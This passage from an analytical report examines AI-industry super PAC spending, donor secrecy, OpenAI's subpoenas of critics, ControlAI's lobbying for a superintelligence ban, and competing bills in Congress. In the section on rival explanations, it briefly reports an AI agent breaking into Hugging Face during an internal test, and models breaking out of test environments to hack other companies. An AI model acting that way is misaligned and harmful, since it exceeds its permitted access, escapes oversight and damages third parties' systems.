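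More than a third of the two networks' independent expenditures went to one primary in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Bores, was a state legislator who had led the work on New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future supported the final act but opposed Bores, largely because he had wanted a stricter version. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

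The networks became more cautious afterwards. A few days before the general election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its 41 winners are weak evidence that its money changed results. Outside the Bores race, it spent the most on Darline Graham, backing her with $5.2 million. She was a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina and lost, although the state is heavily Republican.

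Both networks were small next to the biggest spenders in American politics. Fairshake spent $166 million on the midterms and Elon Musk more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. But Leading the Future's lead committee alone raised more than 15 times what SFF's evaluators had recommended for the American lobbying groups in 2025. Matching the industry's election spending takes far more money than paying for briefings.

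### How donors to a super PAC stay unnamed

A super PAC must name its donors, but one of those donors can be an organisation that keeps its own donors private. With Public First Action, this works as follows:

1. Someone gives money to Public First Action, which is a 501(c)(4) and doesn't have to publish the person's name.
2. Public First Action adds the gift to its general funds. Tax law lets it spend some of these funds on elections, as long as elections aren't its main activity.
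3. It transfers money to a super PAC, such as the Jobs and Democracy PAC.
4. The super PAC reports to the FEC that the money came from Public First Action.
5. The super PAC buys advertisements. Voters who look up its donors find Public First Action, but not the people who gave to it.

Federal law forbids giving to a super PAC in someone else's name, so a donor may not use a non-profit simply to pass on a gift meant for the super PAC. Such a violation is hard to prove once the gift is mixed with other money.

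Anthropic's gifts are public because the company chose to announce them. A spokesperson said that Anthropic had barred the use of the first $20 million in federal elections, although many people had assumed it would pay for campaign advertisements, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

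By April 2026 Public First Action had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million. Transformer reasoned that, because of the restriction, all of this must have come from other donors, none of whom the group had named.

By the end of September, the sum had grown to $24.3 million. Public First Action had given $15.4 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to the Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. The total was about 82% of everything the network's three super PACs had raised, leaving out transfers between them, and voters could not find out the names of the people it came from.

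Anthropic's restriction keeps its money out of campaign advertisements, but the gift still helps the network influence elections. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can send more of its other donors' money to super PACs. Spending $40 million on education also makes it easier for the group to show that elections are not its main activity. Anthropic may not have intended either effect, but any large gift with this condition would have both.

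Anthropic's staff have also given openly to the network's super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and another employee, Peter Lofgren, gave almost as much. In April 2026 the company set up a separate committee, AnthroPAC. It can give directly to candidates, but employees may each contribute no more than $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

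### Which side is more open?

Transformer pointed out that Public First Action's secrecy looks worse because Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC. Michael Cohen was right to call Public First Action's arrangement "pretty standard", since many American groups do the same, but that doesn't help a voter who wants to know who paid for an advertisement.

Leading the Future is open about the money that enters its super PACs, but less so about the rest of its network. It helps fund Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for the federal rules the industry prefers. Build American AI almost certainly has other donors, which it doesn't name. Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's AI policy, is also a 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private. In April, Transformer knew of only one AI group, Public First Action, that was passing money from undisclosed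 donors to super PACs, though it expected Innovation Council Action to set up a super PAC of its own.

Named donations can also hide a company's involvement. Brockman gives as a private individual, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms even though its president is one of the largest donors. Federal law bars government contractors, including the AI company Perplexity, from making such contributions, but Leading the Future received $100,000 from a legally separate company called Perplex AI.

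Some of the industry's spending is also hard to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which monitors election spending, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were using shell companies to hide whom they paid. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware companies that registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the allegation is correct, voters can see who funds Leading the Future's super PACs but not which firms make their advertisements.

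The donors matter more for judging a conflict of interest. A voter can find out that Andreessen invests in AI companies and discount his super PAC's advertisements accordingly. Nobody can do this for the $24.3 million from Public First Action, which might have come from worried academics, Anthropic shareholders or both. Leading the Future's super PACs are clearly more open about their donors than Public First's. They are also more open than ControlAI, although ControlAI spends its money persuading lawmakers and doesn't pay for election advertisements.

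### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to try to learn who funded some of the non-profits that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional company. Its lawyers sent them as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought over the plan. NBC News reported in October that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

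OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the company also subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53, the California transparency bill that Encode was co-sponsoring. He said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had spoken to about its restructuring.

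Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said Encode's legal brief supporting Musk's side raised questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. It was reasonable to ask Encode whether Musk paid for its work, since it had chosen to take part in his case. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the company's ownership.

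Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. The Future of Life Institute had received $10 million from him in 2015, a gift that was already public. Calvin said that Encode objected to the demands through its lawyers and handed over no documents, and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

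The subpoenas still burdened small groups, which had to find lawyers to answer a company with far more money. Johnston said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. SFF had already published a $50,000 recommendation for Encode from its 2024 round, so OpenAI could have identified one of Encode's funders without going to court.

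## Has the lobbying changed policy?

Campaigners have helped to change the law in at least one US state, but by early December 2026 Britain, the United States and Canada still had no national law restricting superintelligence. ControlAI had won a lot of attention and some public commitments, and turned its main demand into a bill. But much of what happened in the autumn of 2026 had other likely causes.

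### From attention to law

Getting a legislator's attention is much easier than getting a public commitment, and few proposals become law. The table separates these outcomes.

| Outcome | UK | US | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Over 150 lawmakers briefed; two Lords debates | 18 members of Congress and over 90 offices briefed | About 100 lawmakers briefed; several hearings |
| Public commitments | Over 125 lawmakers for binding regulation, over 70 for a ban | Sponsors of several bills; a voluntary accord with AI companies | Over 30 lawmakers for a ban |
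| Proposed law | Alex Sobel's ban; shutdown powers | Two ban bills and several milder ones | No known bill to ban superintelligence |
| Enacted law | None | State laws only | None |

The state laws are the clearest successes, and they match the demands of the more moderate groups. California's law, which Encode co-sponsored, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. ControlAI had no known role in any of these laws.

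The British government has made promises but has not proposed a law of its own. Andy Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current US Congress ends in early January. Bernie Sanders intends to revive his ban in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

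### What research says about lobbying

The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because lobbyists choose whom to approach. A group that mostly met sympathetic lawmakers would look effective even if it changed nobody's mind.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them. In their model, a legislator cares about several policies but has too little time and staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who supplies research or draft text lets the legislator do more on one policy without doing less on the others. Suppose an MP's office can spare 100 hours a year for writing laws, and a bill takes 300. Even an MP who strongly supported the bill couldn't write it within a year, but could easily present one that somebody else had written.

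This describes ControlAI's work with Sobel well, since he already wanted a ban and ControlAI had the lawyers. It fits the ordinary briefings less well. Most of the lawmakers Leticia García Martínez met knew little about AI, so she was trying to give them a new concern rather than help them act on one they already had. If Hall and Deardorff are right, ControlAI would now gain more by helping its keenest supporters with speeches and amendments than by collecting more signatures.

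Experiments on whether information changes legislators' behaviour have had mixed results. Adam Zelizer randomly chose which members of a US state legislature would receive briefings on particular bills. He reported in 2019 that briefings made members more likely to co-sponsor a bill, and that the effect spread to colleagues who shared their offices. This supports Andrea Miotti's belief that each supporter makes the next one easier to win. But Zelizer, Matthew Camp and Michael Schwam-Baird found no measurable effect when they later ran four lobbying experiments in two state legislatures.

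Money seems to matter less in lobbying than most people assume. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues on which groups had lobbied in Washington and drew on interviews with more than 300 people involved. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues, partly because blocking a change is easier than making one. When policy did change, it often changed substantially.

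This finding is encouraging for ControlAI given its small budget, but otherwise mostly discouraging, because ControlAI wants a very large change while AI companies only have to prevent one. The finding also doesn't mean that money is useless, since the 98 issues would never have included a cause that nobody could afford to raise in Washington.

Donations help people get meetings. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal campaign group that emailed 191 congressional offices, asking them to meet some of its supporters. All the supporters were political donors, but the emails were randomly assigned to call them either donors or only constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases when the email called them donors, and in 2.4% when it did not.

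ControlAI offers no donations, so in Washington it should expect to meet junior staff more often than members of Congress, and its American record fits this. British MPs face strict limits on campaign spending and need donors less, which may be one reason cold emails worked so well in London. However, Kalla and Broockman measured donors' access to legislators, which doesn't necessarily change how legislators vote.

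Nobody has run an experiment to test the effect of ControlAI's briefings. The group could do so cheaply by briefing lawmakers in random order and comparing what the first half say in public with what the second half say before they are briefed. Its plan to brief every member of Congress would be a good opportunity to do this.

### Before and after July 2026

The order of events shows which of ControlAI's results could not have come from the incidents of that summer.

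| Date | ControlAI's campaign | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to December 2025 | Briefings begin; British supporters pass 100 | Open letter calls for a ban on superintelligence |
| January to March 2026 | Lords debates; shutdown amendment with 11 MPs | |
| April to June 2026 | 125 British supporters; finished draft of the ban; Canadian campaign for a ban | Anthropic announces its Mythos model; draft AI bill in Congress |
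| July 2026 | Sobel announces his bill | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach; two House bills follow |
| 8 to 11 September | Sobel introduces the bill; over 70 lawmakers back it | Jacob Coxon's resignation makes news |
| 12 to 24 September | Sanders and Greg Casar introduce bans on which ControlAI advised | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress |
| November | | Democrats win Congress; outline of the SAFE AI Act; Burnham's warning |
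| 3 December | | Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act |

ControlAI had therefore won most of its British signatures and written its bill before July. The 70 lawmakers' open support for a ban, the American bans and nearly all the movement on licensing came later.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when a problem, a ready-made solution and a favourable political moment coincide. Campaigners can rarely create the moment, but they can prepare a solution in advance. ControlAI did this in Britain, where it had a bill ready when the summer's incidents made the subject urgent.

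### What else could explain the autumn?

The most obvious rival explanation is a run of incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House.

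Lieu and Moran had probably settled most of the bill's text before they knew the details of the Hugging Face breach, although the bill looks like a direct response to it. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, involving systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Congress was already working on legislation before July. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, took its main provisions from a draft its sponsors had released in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces a shift in the American debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its "unprecedented cyber capabilities". The shift included even Trump administration officials who had previously dismissed such risks.

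The incidents explain the later bills better, because the sponsors cite them. When Sara Jacobs released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, she complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer gave recent incidents and experts' warnings as reasons to hurry, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Politicians don't always know or reveal what moved them, but the reasons they give publicly are better evidence than timing alone.

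Coxon's departure probably mattered less. He left his research job at Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could kill everyone. García Martínez had found in her briefings that insiders who give up well-paid jobs are persuasive. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the summer's incidents (ARI, 2026). But a resignation creates pressure to act, not support for a particular policy, and Sobel's bill was already complete.

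On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The next day Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. On this point, the Act is closer to Amodei's proposal than to ControlAI's. Schiff also wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI and had heard about the threat to humankind "for years", so ControlAI's recent American briefings are unlikely to be the source of his concern.

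Voters were worried too. In a September poll reported in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In one midterm exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined two very different concerns, and some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills without ever having thought about extinction. Public opinion also changes too slowly to explain why so many bills appeared within a few months, though it does explain why politicians expected to gain from them.

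In Britain, Burnham based his November warning partly on advice from the AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also described a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had involved AI tools, and mentioned talks with Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but Burnham also had these other reasons to worry.

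ControlAI has had the most influence on the British ban, which would not exist in its present form without the group. It probably also deserves much of the credit for the 70 signatures, although the summer's news must have made signing easier. There is little evidence that it caused the American licensing bills.

### The $50 million forecast

Miotti and colleagues think ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They expect this to take "the next few years", without giving a date.

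ControlAI argues that most decision-makers have never heard the case for extinction risk in plain terms. By the time of its plan, it had held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had not heard of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. It also thinks a ban should be cheaper to win than most political fights. Campaigns on abortion or marijuana can cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side is trying to defeat the other, but ControlAI expects less opposition to a ban because almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence.

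This underestimates the opposition. People who oppose a ban mostly doubt that extinction is likely, or fear that a rival country would build the technology first. Amodei, who has heard the argument many times, accepts that the risks are serious but still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

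The $50 million would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. ControlAI's record suggests it would take longer. Roughly one employee met 18 members in five months. At that rate, 18 employees would need about eight months to meet all 535, and perhaps more, since the first 18 members were presumably among the most willing. The budget would also pay for about six people to brief state legislators, and for campaigns in the EU and the rest of the G7 as large as the current British one.

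Advertising would take up another part of the budget. ControlAI's leaders expect to buy roughly two billion views, and they think the average person must see each key message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Even if every view went to an American adult, each adult would see only about seven or eight advertisements, barely enough for one message in one country, and those would be divided among several messages.

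Miotti and colleagues admit that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. Two of them guessed separately and arrived at similar figures. One had first estimated the chance of passing each major barrier, but he worried that adding more barriers would arbitrarily lower the overall probability, so he used his instinct instead.

He was right that such calculations can mislead, but they also show how much a forecast assumes. Suppose a ban requires five things: broad public awareness, an American president who wants a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it, China's agreement and workable inspections. For a 10% chance overall, each step needs a probability of about 63%, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and is due to remain president until January 2029. Ten per cent therefore looks too high for the next few years,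 although a serious accident could change that quickly.

Some online commenters thought the plan's forecast was worthless without a record of accurate predictions, and one complained that the text didn't explain why the larger figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. ControlAI's leaders defended using a guess because they know of no good model of public opinion, but they removed the probability from the title. That was sensible, because a donor could use the 10% to understand how confident the leaders are, but not to compare ControlAI with another charity.

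A more fundamental objection was that warning powerful people about AI can make things worse. Elon Musk's fear of AI helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and concern about safety led to Anthropic. The commenter predicted that politicians, whose job is to get power, would respond by racing to build AI for military use and social control. ControlAI's side replied that Sam Altman was already an entrepreneur and Amodei already an AI researcher, so both had continued their earlier work. They also argued that governments divide decisions among many people, which should favour caution if those people understand the danger.

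This reply is only partly convincing. Governments built nuclear weapons knowing how dangerous they were, and later agreed to limit them. But politicians will hear about AI's military value from the companies whether or not ControlAI briefs them, so the group's briefings probably add little to a race.

Another commenter wanted at least 90% of ControlAI's growth to be in the United States, because Congress pays little attention to foreign laws. The plan assigns about 60% of advertising spending to the United States, and its supporters hope that two or three determined middle-sized countries could start negotiations. The commenter has the better argument about enforcement, since a treaty would achieve very little without the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, but ControlAI may still be able to learn for less money in smaller parliaments.

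The forecast also implies steeply falling returns. If the chance without new money is close to zero, the first $50 million a year adds ten percentage points. The next $450 million adds 20 more, or a little over two points for each $50 million. On ControlAI's own figures, donors have much more reason to help it reach $50 million a year than to fund its expansion beyond that.

### Bans and licences in Congress

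Congress has three serious alternatives to a ban, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares in detail. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. The table compares them with the Sanders and Casar bills.

| | Ban bills | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
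|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sanders, Casar | Beyer, Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Republican support | None known | Maloy | None so far | None so far |
| Who tests models | A new department for AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main restriction | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause until safety rules exist | Models must meet government standards before use, even inside the company | Companies need approval before release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

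The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the bans. It would let the government limit how quickly a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that regulators could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research, which ControlAI's British bill would also prohibit. But the SAFE AI Act leaves this decision to officials, and a future administration that liked AI companies might never use the power.

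Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The testing would also need far more staff. The existing American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require companies with very expensive and commercially successful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help the bill.

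The milder bills have better prospects than a ban, but none would pass easily. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will have 56, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

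Trump's opposition is a particular problem for the MONITOR Act, because his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Wiblin expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as protecting AI models from theft by China, and possibly from mandatory incident reporting and kill switches.

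### Does demanding a ban help the milder bills?

Supporters of a ban can argue that their demand makes licensing look moderate. A senator who thinks a ban goes too far can vote for government testing instead and tell worried voters that something has changed. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found an example in the American civil rights movement, where outside funding for moderate groups rose as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s.

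Phil Aroneanu's new group, Irreplaceable, is spending at least $1 million on a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. He told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The group modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which never won a freeze, though some historians credit it with pushing Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

Other evidence suggests that a radical demand alone does little to help moderate groups. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, using fictional or simplified accounts of the animal rights and climate movements. Support for a moderate group rose when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the other group had only a radical agenda. ControlAI has a radical agenda and conventional tactics, so on this evidence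 it would not make moderate groups more popular with the public. Legislators who bargain over bills may react differently.

The opposite view is that calls for a ban damage milder proposals by association. Opponents can describe any safety rule as the first step towards stopping AI, and Republicans who might accept audits could refuse to join a coalition that includes Sanders. Supporters of a ban might also attack a compromise as inadequate. Casar responded to Amodei's latest proposals by calling again for a ban, and ControlAI believes that vague concern about AI produces weak policies that fail to prevent superintelligence.

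ControlAI's worry is reasonable if legislators see a licensing law as all that is needed. A weak law could satisfy voters and leave the most dangerous research untouched. But a licensing law would also create the inspectors and legal powers that any ban would need, which the country would otherwise lack.

Some groups support both kinds of measure. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited, and it also signed ARI's letter asking the Senate for binding standards and independent audits. ControlAI did not sign the letter.

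So far there is little sign that the bans have hurt the milder bills. Trahan's FRONTIER Act originally blocked many new state rules on AI. After the bans appeared, she changed it to protect stricter state laws, and the SAFE AI Act attracted a Republican sponsor. The election and the summer's incidents could explain both changes, so neither shows that the bans helped. A closer vote would be more informative, because Sanders, Casar and their allies would then have to decide whether to support a law that regulates superintelligence without banning it.
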